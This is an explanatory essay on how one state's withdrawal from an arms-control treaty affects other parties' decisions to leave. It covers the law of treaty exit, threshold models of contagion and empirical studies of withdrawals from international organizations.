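# How One State's Withdrawal from an Arms-Control Treaty Affects Whether Others Leave

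## How a state leaves an arms-control treaty

An arms-control treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on the weapons they may build, hold or use. Many of these treaties allow a state to withdraw legally, which ends its own obligations. If the treaty has many members, it still binds the rest, and each of them has to decide again whether the benefits of membership still outweigh the drawbacks. Other members sometimes leave too, but not always.

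In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear material. No other party has followed. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines, lost five European members in under two months: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. More states left the landmine treaty even though a neighbour with nuclear weapons is a far graver matter than a neighbour with landmines. The law of exit partly explains this difference, because it determines who is told of a withdrawal, how early,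 and what they may lawfully do in response.

### The steps of an exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets general rules for making and ending treaties. Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Unanimous consent is hard to get, so in practice a state's ability to leave depends almost entirely on the treaty's own withdrawal clause.

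To leave a treaty, a state has a senior official, usually the foreign minister, write to the depositary, the government or body that keeps the treaty's official records (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*). The letter gives a date on which the state will cease to be a party. A notice period follows, often of six months or a year. If the state does nothing more, the exit takes effect when the period ends.

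Arms-control treaties tend to set additional conditions for withdrawal. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), requires a departing state to give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and to state its reasons. The article gives the Council no vote on the withdrawal, but it puts the matter, while the state is still a party, before the one UN body that can order sanctions.

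During the notice period, the treaty still fully binds the departing state. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, adds that the state remains responsible after it leaves for any breach it committed before the withdrawal took effect. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but revoked it after a South African court held the notice unconstitutional in February 2017.

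Once the exit takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from future performance of the treaty, but rights, obligations and legal situations that arose under the treaty before that date remain. The state also remains bound by customary law, the rules that states follow as binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. Unless the treaty allows otherwise, a state must withdraw from all of it, not just from individual articles. A state that skips the required steps legally remains a party and is probably in breach.

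When one side leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends and the other side is released without having to act. A treaty with many members normally continues for those who remain, even if their number drops below what the treaty needed to enter into force. Each further withdrawal therefore requires another government to decide to leave, give notice with its reasons, and wait out the notice period.

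### Who judges the reason

The NPT's exit rule is a supreme-interests clause. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. On paper this is demanding, because the events must be out of the ordinary, concern nuclear weapons rather than, say, a trade dispute, and threaten something the state cannot do without.

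The state that wants to leave, though, is the one that "decides". The United States and the Soviet Union put nearly the same clause into their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes the law professor Abram Chayes, who pointed out in 1972 that the text left all these questions to the withdrawing party alone. Other governments may think the reason is a pretext and may respond with sanctions or isolation, but the clause gives them no way to overrule the decision.

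A state also does not have to write much. The Mine Ban Treaty calls for a full explanation of the reasons for leaving, and Estonia's notice, which the depositary circulated in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cited "the deteriorated security situation" and came with an explanatory note. When North Korea first gave notice under the NPT, in 1993, it cited both a military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war and a demand for special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). Such inspections are part of how the treaty is enforced, so a standard that lets a state treat one as the emergency that justifies leaving does little to restrain it.

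The duty to give reasons still has some use, because the withdrawing state has to put a claim on the record. Other governments can compare that claim with the facts and with what they might one day want to claim.

### Treaties without an exit clause

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that leaves under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The drafters argued over which treaties imply such a right. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely, along with peace treaties and boundary settlements. The final text has a general test instead of a list.

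The UN Secretary-General applied this rule in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. He took the position that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and Denmark formally refused its consent. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, and it seems to have accepted that it was still a party. However, Helfer lists several states that did leave organizations with no exit clause, including Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. These states returned within a few years, and they and the organizations agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation.

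### Suspension, expiry, violation and breach

People use "leaving a treaty" loosely for several things that have different legal effects on the parties that remain.

A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out some or all of its obligations but remains a party. The Vienna Convention permits this where the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, and it requires the parties to avoid acts during the suspension that would obstruct a return to normal operation. Governments also announce suspensions that no rule permits. A treaty that expires ends for every party on a fixed date, so no one has to leave. The NPT could have expired after its initial term of twenty-five years, but in May 1995 its parties decided to continue it indefinitely.

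A state can also violate a treaty without leaving it, usually in secret but sometimes openly. Unlike exit, a material breach gives the other parties rights under Article 60. A breach is material if it is a repudiation that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty toward the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Arms-control treaties can easily fit that description, since each party's restraint often makes sense only while the others hold back too.

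A lawful withdrawal gives the remaining parties none of these options. The departing state has broken no promise, so, as Helfer observes, they cannot respond with reciprocal non-compliance. A government that no longer wants to be bound after a rival withdraws must publicly invoke the withdrawal clause and wait out its own notice period. States can therefore be lawfully released from their obligations sooner when a rival violates the treaty than when it withdraws lawfully.

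A state could instead argue that another state's exit is a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 allows withdrawal on this ground, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, the argument would probably fail on the first condition, because the clause shows that the drafters foresaw withdrawals. Helfer cites a reviewer's 2004 finding that no state had ever won a court case on this ground. He suspects that states have little use for the doctrine because ordinary exit is so much easier.

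The Vienna Convention entered into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so its articles apply to the NPT only to the extent that they also reflect customary law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a summary for trade officials, presents the whole Convention as codified custom. Helfer is more careful and treats the customary status of the exit rules as an open question. One leading commentator doubts that Article 56 was custom in 1969 but thinks it has become so since. This uncertainty has limited effect on the NPT, because the treaty has its own withdrawal clause.

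### Why treaties permit exit at all

According to Helfer, states write an exit clause into a treaty that is supposed to last because the clause works like insurance. Governments negotiate without knowing how their rivals will behave or what new dangers will appear. Nobody can force them to ratify, so they join only if they expect to gain.

An exit clause can make a state willing to join a treaty, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a treaty if things go well and lose 40 if they go badly, and it puts the chance of the bad outcome at one in four. Its expected gain is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, so it stays out. If an exit clause lets it leave early and cut the loss to 10, the expected gain becomes 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, and it joins. For the same reason, states that would have joined anyway can accept deeper limits than they otherwise would. Helfer adds that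 an exit clause lets a government under pressure leave openly when it might otherwise have stayed and cheated.

The drawback is that every other party has the same right to leave. Each can use it when compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to use it to extract concessions. Even a state that wants the treaty to work has less reason to take steps such as dismantling a weapons programme if its partners may be gone in a year. In the example above, once the chance of a bad outcome exceeds one half, a state should again expect to be worse off by joining, even with the exit clause. Negotiators therefore try to make leaving hard enough to sustain cooperation, but not so hard that some states never join and others break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. The supreme-interests clause is one such compromise. It has solemn wording and a compulsory delay, but no outside body judges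 the decision to withdraw.

This account is persuasive, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Helfer takes the wide variety of exit clauses as a sign that governments bargain over them rather than simply copy them from older treaties. A 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau fits the account less well. In their random sample of 142 agreements, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. If exit is valuable insurance, one would expect states to want it most in security agreements. However, most of the sampled treaties had only two parties, so the finding may be weak evidence about large arms-control treaties like the NPT.

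### Contagion and shared shock

Withdrawal contagion occurs when one party's exit from a treaty causes another's. The state that leaves first is the first leaver, and a state that leaves because of it is a follower. A shared shock is an outside event, such as a war, that gives several parties their own reasons to leave, so that each would have left even if the others had stayed. Contagion and shared shocks look the same in the depositary's files, where both appear as a series of withdrawal notices a few weeks or months apart. They differ in whether the later state would have stayed if the earlier one had not left, which nobody can observe directly.

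Timing is the most obvious clue to whether one state's withdrawal influenced another's, but it is fairly weak. A follower has to decide after the first leaver does, yet states reacting separately to the same war will also act one after another, because some parliaments are slower than others. The date of the decision is more informative than the date of the notice. The Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines* reported that the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states announced their landmine decision in a joint statement in March 2025, so it is hard to call any of the four a first leaver.

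A government's stated reasons for leaving are a little more informative. If it names another party's exit as its reason, that is evidence of contagion. Failing to mention another exit is only weak evidence against contagion, because a government chooses which reasons to give, and an outside threat sounds like a better reason than a neighbour's example.

If a state's defence ministry had recommended leaving, or its parliament had begun the procedure, before any other state left, then the first exit cannot have given it the idea, though it may still have persuaded it to go ahead. A war can bring several governments close to leaving while each waits for another to take the criticism for going first. In that case, the war and the first exit both help cause the later exits.

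The best evidence on whether later exits were caused by a shared shock, such as a war, or by the first exit comes from similar states that stayed. The ideal comparison is between parties that felt the shock but had little reason to care about the first exit and parties that cared about the exit but were not affected by the shock. If only states near the war leave, the war is the more likely cause. If distant states that had relied on the first leaver's restraint also start to leave, contagion from the first exit is more likely. Treaties seldom have groups this distinct, and a state that felt both pressures and stayed shows only that the two together were not enough to make it leave.

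## How one exit changes the choice facing the other parties

Every party to an arms-control treaty gives up some security by staying in, because the weapons it forbids could reduce some danger the party faces. Leaving also has disadvantages, including the expense of the weapons, possible sanctions, the loss of members-only benefits, and the reaction of other states, which may arm in turn. Under a simple decision rule, a party leaves when the security it gives up by staying outweighs these disadvantages.

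Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 4 by staying in the treaty and 10 by leaving, so it stays. Then a neighbour gives notice of withdrawal. If this only raises the state's loss from staying to 9, it still stays. If the neighbour's exit also lowers the loss from leaving to 8, the state leaves, although neither change would have been enough alone. An ally that reduced the loss from staying from 9 to 7, for example by promising to defend the state, would keep it in the treaty.

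Governments don't work with numbers this exact, and a government's foreign and defence ministries may well disagree about both. The rule is still useful because an exit can increase the danger of staying, reduce the drawbacks of leaving, or both, and countering each effect requires different policies.

### What pushes other parties toward leaving

Once its withdrawal takes effect, the first leaver is free to arm. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, notes that scholars usually model security cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A state that keeps to the limits is vulnerable because others can exploit its restraint. How much less secure the remaining parties become depends on whom the leaver threatens and on its breakout time, the time it needs to gain the prohibited capability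 after it stops observing the limits. A neighbour that needs ten years to build a weapon is less alarming than one that needs three months.

A rival's exit also gives a state less to lose by leaving, because the state's own departure no longer risks ending the rival's restraint under the treaty.

When a state leaves, the remaining parties also lose the treaty's inspections of that state and the data it used to report. Suppose inspectors had confirmed that it had no banned missiles, but a year after its exit foreign intelligence services can say only that it has between zero and twenty. A cautious defence ministry will prepare for a number near twenty. The remaining parties therefore give up more security by staying bound, even if the state that left has built no banned missiles.

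Leaving second is easier to defend than leaving first. Helfer argues that a state that benefits from other parties' compliance and then leaves before doing its own part damages its reputation about as much as if it had broken the treaty. An exit in response to changed circumstances is easier to justify, particularly if the change was unforeseen or hit the departing state especially hard. A later leaver can cite the first exit as such a change, whereas the first has to find one elsewhere. If a hostile neighbour has just left a treaty that barred it from building nuclear weapons, its withdrawal is a fairly convincing "extraordinary event" under a supreme-interests clause.

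A state also attracts less criticism for leaving a treaty if many others are already outside it. In March 2005 the United States left a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. According to Helfer, a State Department official defended the decision by saying 70 per cent of the parties to the main consular treaty had never joined the protocol, so the United States was "joining an existing majority". Although the official was counting states that had never joined, each exit also increases the number outside.

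An exit can also change what governments believe about one another. Several may privately doubt a treaty while each thinks it is alone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a similar problem with family planning. People who adopt it may hide the fact for fear of standing out, so others who would have followed them never find out. A withdrawal notice publicly shows that at least one government no longer thinks the treaty worth keeping. If another government concludes that two more exits are likely within a year, its expected loss rises before either happens. The inference that others may leave is strongest when the first leaver resembles the remaining parties, and much weaker when it is an isolated government.

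Finally, domestic opponents of the treaty gain a precedent. The evidence for this comes mostly from Britain's departure from the European Union, not from arms control. Walter (2020), in *Brexit domino?*, argues that voters use another country's exit to judge whether leaving is feasible and desirable, so support for leaving grows when that exit goes well and shrinks when it goes badly. The London School of Economics (LSE 2023) published similar findings about nationalist parties in continental Europe, whose demands for exit multiplied when Brexit seemed to be going well. When it began to disappoint, they turned to reforming the EU from within. Malet and Walter (2023), in *The reverberations of British Brexit politics abroad*, cite several earlier studies that found only a deterrent effect and others that found both deterrence and encouragement.

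A precedent can therefore also help a treaty's defenders. However, as soon as a state gives notice, opponents can cite its exit as proof that leaving is possible, while it may take years to learn whether leaving was wise. The Brexit findings also depend on heavy media coverage abroad, which few arms-control treaties receive. In arms control, the precedent probably matters more to legislators and officials who already want to leave than to voters.

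### What keeps them in

The remaining parties can punish the first state to leave, and any government thinking of leaving next will notice. Schmidt compared how often states ratified agreements with a departing state before and after its exit. Fellow members of the treaty ratified fewer agreements with it afterward, while states outside the treaty showed no similar change. He attributes this partly to the members' direct experience of a broken commitment and partly to the material harm they suffer. Retaliation is therefore more likely over a security treaty than over a human rights treaty, where one state's exit does the others little harm. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies already knew it planned to leave, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

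In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) expect states that leave an international organization (IO) to suffer for it. They treat membership as a promise that ties a government's hands, so leaving gives others a reason to trust that government less. But punishing the first state to leave deters a second only if the second expects the same treatment. A state that leaves because a dangerous rival has just left may expect sympathy instead. Punishment should therefore deter governments that merely find the treaty inconvenient more than those that feel threatened.

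The remaining parties can also recommit in public, as Schmidt reports they did after the United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear agreement. A public pledge reassures governments that were wondering who else might leave, and it makes a later exit more embarrassing for the government that gave it. But pledges are easiest to make for governments that never considered leaving, so one conspicuous refusal to join a statement may be more informative than twenty signatures on it. Schelkle (2024), writing about the European Union after Brexit, argues that fending off a domino effect arguably took a sustained collective effort. If so, the fact that no other member followed does not show that the first exit put no pressure on them.

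Alliance guarantees directly reduce the security loss, because a state gains less from its own nuclear weapons if it trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it. The ally can also discourage the state from leaving by making its protection conditional on treaty membership. Guarantees stop working if the state doubts the ally's promise. If the ally is the first to leave the treaty, the state might lose confidence in the treaty and the guarantee at once.

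Benefits reserved for members also discourage states from leaving. Helfer distinguishes treaties whose benefits outsiders cannot share from those that benefit everyone. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses its lower tariffs, which may be enough to keep it in even if the exit clause is very permissive. By contrast, cleaner air under an environmental treaty still benefits a state that has left. Most arms-control treaties resemble the environmental case, because a state that leaves still benefits from the other parties' restraint until they leave too.

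Some arms-control treaties also offer members a private benefit, such as the NPT's help with civilian nuclear programmes. But Helfer describes the risk that a state will build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave on three months' notice. Only future benefits, such as further deliveries of reactor fuel, give a state a reason to stay.

### Ten states and their exit thresholds

In a treaty with many parties, each exit changes the choice for those that remain, so one exit may set off another. Granovetter modeled this kind of process, using riots as his main example. In his model, a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Similarly, a treaty party's exit threshold is the number of other parties that must leave before it does.

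The decision rule determines a state's exit threshold, the number of other parties that must leave before it does. Suppose the state loses 4 by staying and would lose 10 by leaving, and each exit by another party adds 2 to the loss from staying and subtracts 1 from the loss from leaving. After n exits, the state leaves if 4 + 2n > 10 − n. This is true when n is greater than 2, so its exit threshold is three.

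In a hypothetical treaty with ten parties, A to J, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. State A leaves without waiting for anyone. One exit is enough for B, two are enough for C, and the process continues until all ten have left. A second case is identical except that B's threshold is 2 instead of 1.

| Exits so far | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A leaves | A leaves |
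| 1 | B leaves | Nobody leaves |
| 2 | C leaves | Not reached |
| 3 to 9 | D to J leave, one at a time | Not reached |
| Total exits | 10 | 1 |

Let N(t) be the number of states that have left by round t, and let F(n) be the number of states whose threshold is n or less. Then N(t + 1) = F(N(t)), and exits stop when F(N) = N. With the original thresholds, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(9) = 10, so all ten states leave. With B's threshold at 2, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the exits stop at one, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

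Granovetter's own example compares two crowds of a hundred people in a square. He imagines newspapers describing one as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person. It is just as risky to infer from a single exit without followers that the remaining parties are firmly committed. In the ten-state treaty that stopped at one exit, suppose that J later leaves for unrelated reasons, perhaps after a coup. With two states out, B and C leave. That makes four exits, which is enough for D and E to leave, and the rest follow.

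Another of Granovetter's calculations shows that groups with the same average threshold can behave very differently. He gave a hundred people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. At that point, enough people had low thresholds to keep the riot growing. A treaty with some very committed and some very doubtful members may therefore be more fragile than one whose members are all moderately committed.

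Real governments don't follow thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. This is plausibly because a state with a threshold of 2 will sometimes leave after only one exit, which would let withdrawals continue past the gap that stopped them in the example.

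A rival's exit matters more than a distant state's, though so far every exit has counted equally. Granovetter makes a similar adjustment by giving friends more weight. In his example, a person will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. He sees 48 rioters among 100 people, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting. If friends count double, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins.

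Weights can cancel the protection that a higher threshold gives. If B's threshold is 2 but B counts A's exit double because A is its main rival, B leaves at once and all the others follow. With the original thresholds, if A is far away and B counts A's exit as only half, B stays and no other state leaves after A.

Research on international organizations also suggests that it matters who leaves and how many. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally kill organizations. An earlier version of their paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, makes exceptions for when a larger share of members leaves at around the same time and, more tentatively, when a key member such as a regional power leaves. It adds that an exit can strengthen an organization. Granovetter's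 model allows for this, because joining in may become less attractive at first and more attractive later, as long as each person's net benefit changes sign only once. A treaty's remaining members could likewise become more committed after one exit and still leave after four.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest practical problem is that nobody can observe a threshold in advance. Granovetter admits this, and suggests starting from the order in which people acted and looking for characteristics that predict it. In one test he describes, a researcher fitted the model to data on family planning in 18 Korean villages and used it to predict the results in five others. The model did worse than standard methods when the chosen characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half. Granovetter is cautious even about the good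 results, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand. Arms-control exits are rarer than decisions about family planning and harder to compare. A state's threshold also depends on the situation, so its behaviour over landmines may be a poor guide to what it would do over nuclear weapons.

Someone using the model can also mistake a shared shock for contagion. Granovetter cites the sociologist Max Weber's example of people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Similarly, if a war reduced several states' exit thresholds to zero, each would leave regardless of what the others did. But a state whose threshold fell only from 5 to 1 would still need another state to leave first.

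Governments also act on what they expect others to do. In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done, starting from a point where nobody has acted. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts this with the work of Thomas Schelling, who looked for stable outcomes without following the steps that lead to them and found that there can be several. The ten-state treaty with B's threshold at 2 has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects only A to leave, only A leaves. If everyone expects a general collapse, each state expects the other nine to leave, which is enough even for J, and the treaty collapses. A rumour that changed these expectations could therefore do as much damage as an actual exit.

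Looking ahead can also save a treaty. With the original thresholds, B leaves as soon as A does. But if B foresees that its own exit would lead the other eight to leave, and it prefers a treaty without A to no treaty, it stays even though its threshold has been reached. Whether foresight helps or harms the treaty depends on whether a government believes it can still stop the exits by staying.

### When the notice is a bargaining threat

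The state that gives notice may not want to leave. Helfer says the delay before an exit takes effect gives that state time to demand a better deal and withdraw the threat if it gets one. He thinks this works best in treaties where everyone wants a common rule but disagrees about which one, such as agreements on radio frequencies, and that powerful states are more likely to succeed. The United States went further in the 1970s and 1980s, when it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, to press for changes. It later rejoined both. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) study 488 exits from international organizations since 1914 and conclude that states often withdraw to seek institutional change and that many exits are temporary.

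If a notice may be a bluff, the other parties should discount it. In the earlier example, a state's loss from staying would rise from 4 to 9, and its loss from leaving would fall to 8, if its neighbour left. If the neighbour is equally likely to leave or stay, the state's expected loss from staying is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. That is less than 8, so the state should wait. But waiting is risky if the neighbour can arm quickly, so the state might give its own notice as a precaution, intending to revoke it if the neighbour stays. Other parties could easily mistake the two notices for the start of a collapse.

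The remaining parties may keep a state that threatens to withdraw by offering concessions, but other members then learn that giving notice can win concessions. If the parties refuse, the state may leave. A temporary exit is more dangerous in arms control than in a labour organization, because a state that leaves for three years may return with weapons it built while it was away.

### Rivals, regions and near-universal treaties

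The model predicts that a treaty between two rivals ends when one of them leaves. The other side then only has to decide whether to arm, and it probably will if it fears the state that left and can afford the weapons. The main restraint therefore has to work before either side leaves, when each knows that ending the treaty would also free the other from its limits.

The Soviet Union tried to strengthen that restraint in the 1980s. It feared that an American missile shield would encourage the United States to strike first, according to Nazarkin (2021). It therefore offered to cut its long-range offensive weapons if both sides pledged to stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, at first for 15 to 20 years and later, at the Reykjavik summit, for 10. The United States agreed there to five years, and to another five if a condition about ballistic missiles was met. Moscow was applying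 the decision rule before any exit, since it would limit its offensive weapons only if it could count on continued limits on American defences.

Members of a regional treaty are close together, and several may fear the same state. If that state leaves, its exit strongly affects all of them, and they are likely to leave within a short time of one another. If the danger comes from outside the treaty, they may also leave together, but more because of the shared threat than because of the first exit. Small treaties can also be vulnerable because some treaties end automatically if membership falls below a fixed number. Helfer suggests that such rules can act as tipping points. A 1931 convention on road signals, for example, was to end if fewer than five parties remained. Under a rule like that, the treaty might end before the last few members decide whether to leave.

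Near-universal treaties should survive most single exits, because most members are far from any given leaver, do not fear it and have other reasons to stay. The first leaver's neighbours are the most likely to follow, and the exits should stop with them unless their own departures frighten other states. This can happen because rivalries can link states that have no quarrel with the first leaver. If A's exit moves B to leave, and C is unconcerned about A but fears B, the treaty may lose members one rivalry at a time. The exit of a great power that guarantees many members' security would be more dangerous still, since it would affect all of those members at once.

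## What the records of past withdrawals show

The threshold model can explain how one exit might set off others, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have counted withdrawals going back a century. They have mostly studied withdrawals from international organizations and from treaties of every kind, because arms-control exits alone are too few for statistical analysis.

### How often states leave

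In their 2026 policy brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They find no recent increase, and think people perceive one partly because the press reports threats to leave as if they were exits. By some calculations, governments carry out about one threat in ten. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail, and dropped the threat after winning lower costs. About half of the states that do leave eventually return.

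The one-in-ten figure covers threats to withdraw. A formal notice to a treaty's depositary is a later and more serious step, so the other parties shouldn't assume a 90 per cent chance that a state that has given notice will stay.

Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties, to count withdrawals. From 1945 to 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties a total of 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Only 572 of these withdrawals were unilateral, meaning one state left while others stayed bound. In other cases, states coordinated their exits, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did when they dissolved the alliance in 1991.

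Of the 572 unilateral exits, 222 were first exits. More than nine in ten treaties therefore had no unilateral exit, while the other 350 exits were from treaties that another party had already left. Those 350 exits are weaker evidence of contagion than they may appear, because they would include any state that left thirty years after the first one over an unrelated dispute. A few obsolete treaties that many parties abandoned could also account for a large part of the total.

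| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026 brief | Withdrawals from organizations | 1914–2022 | 387 |
| Same brief | Withdrawals and forced suspensions | Since 1914 | 488 |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024 article | Years in which an organization had at least one announced withdrawal | 1909–2014 | 252 |
| Schmidt | All withdrawals from multilateral treaties | 1945–2010 | 1,430 |
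| Same study | Unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 572 |
| Same study | First unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 222 |

The counts differ partly because the studies define an event differently. If five states announce in the same year that they are leaving an organization, the 2024 article's measure counts one organization-year and the brief counts five withdrawals. The studies also cover different institutions. Political scientists usually define an international organization as a body with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, according to an explainer in Good Authority. The NPT falls outside that definition because it has no secretariat of its own. Schmidt's register includes treaties without secretariats, but he warns that it is more likely to record withdrawals that followed a treaty's rules, and that it omits states that simply stopped complying.

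### Does one exit make another more likely?

Schmidt writes that one state's exit makes others more likely to follow, citing a 2019 article by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. For that reason, he limited his main analysis to first exits. But in their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call contagion "not the norm" and describe the vast majority of exits as one-offs.

The 2019 article covered about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945 and compared explanations based on domestic politics, organizational design and geopolitics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas later summarized the article as finding that the main drivers of withdrawal were geopolitical, including contagion and a widening gap between a state's preferences and those of the other members. In the brief, they cite the article for a narrower claim than Schmidt does, namely that other states become more likely to leave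 after an economically or politically powerful state does.

The two statements are compatible even without that difference, because an exit can multiply a small risk and still leave it small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization has 31 members and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. One member leaves, and the risk for each of the other 30 triples to 0.6 per cent for the next year. The chance that at least one of them leaves in that year is 1 − 0.994³⁰, or about 17 per cent. Without the first exit, it would have been 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6 per cent.

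A researcher with enough data would find that one exit triples every other member's risk of leaving, even though in 83 of a hundred such cases nobody else would leave within the year. Of the 17 cases with a second exit, about six would have had one without the first exit. If the first leaver were so important that its exit raised each remaining member's risk to 2 per cent, the chance of a second exit would be about 45 per cent.

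The brief's main example of contagion is the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. Britain left in 2012. Lithuania left the same year, and by 2017 New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had left too.

When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, the organization lost a quarter of its budget, but there was no run of exits like the one in the 2010s. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, and Denmark pledged extra money. Britain left in 2012 and Denmark in 2016. The later run did not start with the exit of the United States, the larger economy, which suggests that the remaining members' response can matter more than the leaver's size. However, UNIDO is only one case, and its members may have had other reasons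 to leave in the 2010s.

### Why a cluster of exits is weak evidence

One such reason is money. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget, and some of the states that left UNIDO may also have wanted to save on dues. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that exits close together may reflect a shared dissatisfaction. They give the example of the International Whaling Commission, which several states left in reaction to the moratorium on whaling it agreed to in 1982.

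Many of the largest clusters of withdrawals in the data came during political upheavals. Withdrawals peaked in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and some European and Latin American states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. They peaked again in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organizations. Some of these later exits were made under pressure from another state, as when Poland left the International Monetary Fund in 1950 under Soviet pressure. Such exits were neither contagion nor independent reactions to a shared shock.

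States may also leave an agreement together because they have all agreed to join another. In 2004 Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were among the members that left the Central European Free Trade Agreement to join the European Union. Those departures removed 63 per cent of its members, but the agreement survived and later gained six new ones.

Some clusters of withdrawals happen by chance. If five members leave a treaty over twenty years, each in a random year, the chance that at least two leave in the same year is 42 per cent. People notice such pairs and tend to look for a link, but seldom notice exits ten years apart.

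In statistical studies, shared dissatisfaction can also look like contagion. If an organization is failing and its members are slowly giving up on it, the first exit predicts more exits even if no member cares what the others do. Researchers can compare the organization with others of the same age, size and purpose, but they cannot easily measure how useless its members privately think it has become. Some of the effect that the 2019 article attributes to contagion could therefore come from problems that members already shared.

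Walter avoided part of this problem by surveying voters while Britain was negotiating its exit from the EU. Her six survey waves in the other 27 member states covered 58,959 people, and two waves in Switzerland covered 2,241. The encouraging and deterrent effects were both larger among people who followed Brexit closely, and smaller when people interpreted the news to fit what they already believed. This is more direct evidence that a foreign exit changes opinions, but a shift in opinion may be far too small to make a government leave.

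### What fellow members do to the leaver

To measure how far fellow members pull back from a state that leaves a treaty, Schmidt calculated the change in how often they ratified agreements with that state, from before its exit to after, and subtracted the corresponding change among similar states outside the treaty. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of the exit if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

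In Schmidt's small worked example, fellow members ratify an average of 1.5 agreements with the leaver before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, while the average for outsiders falls from 1 to 0.5. The members' average falls by 0.5 more than the outsiders', and he attributes that difference to the exit.

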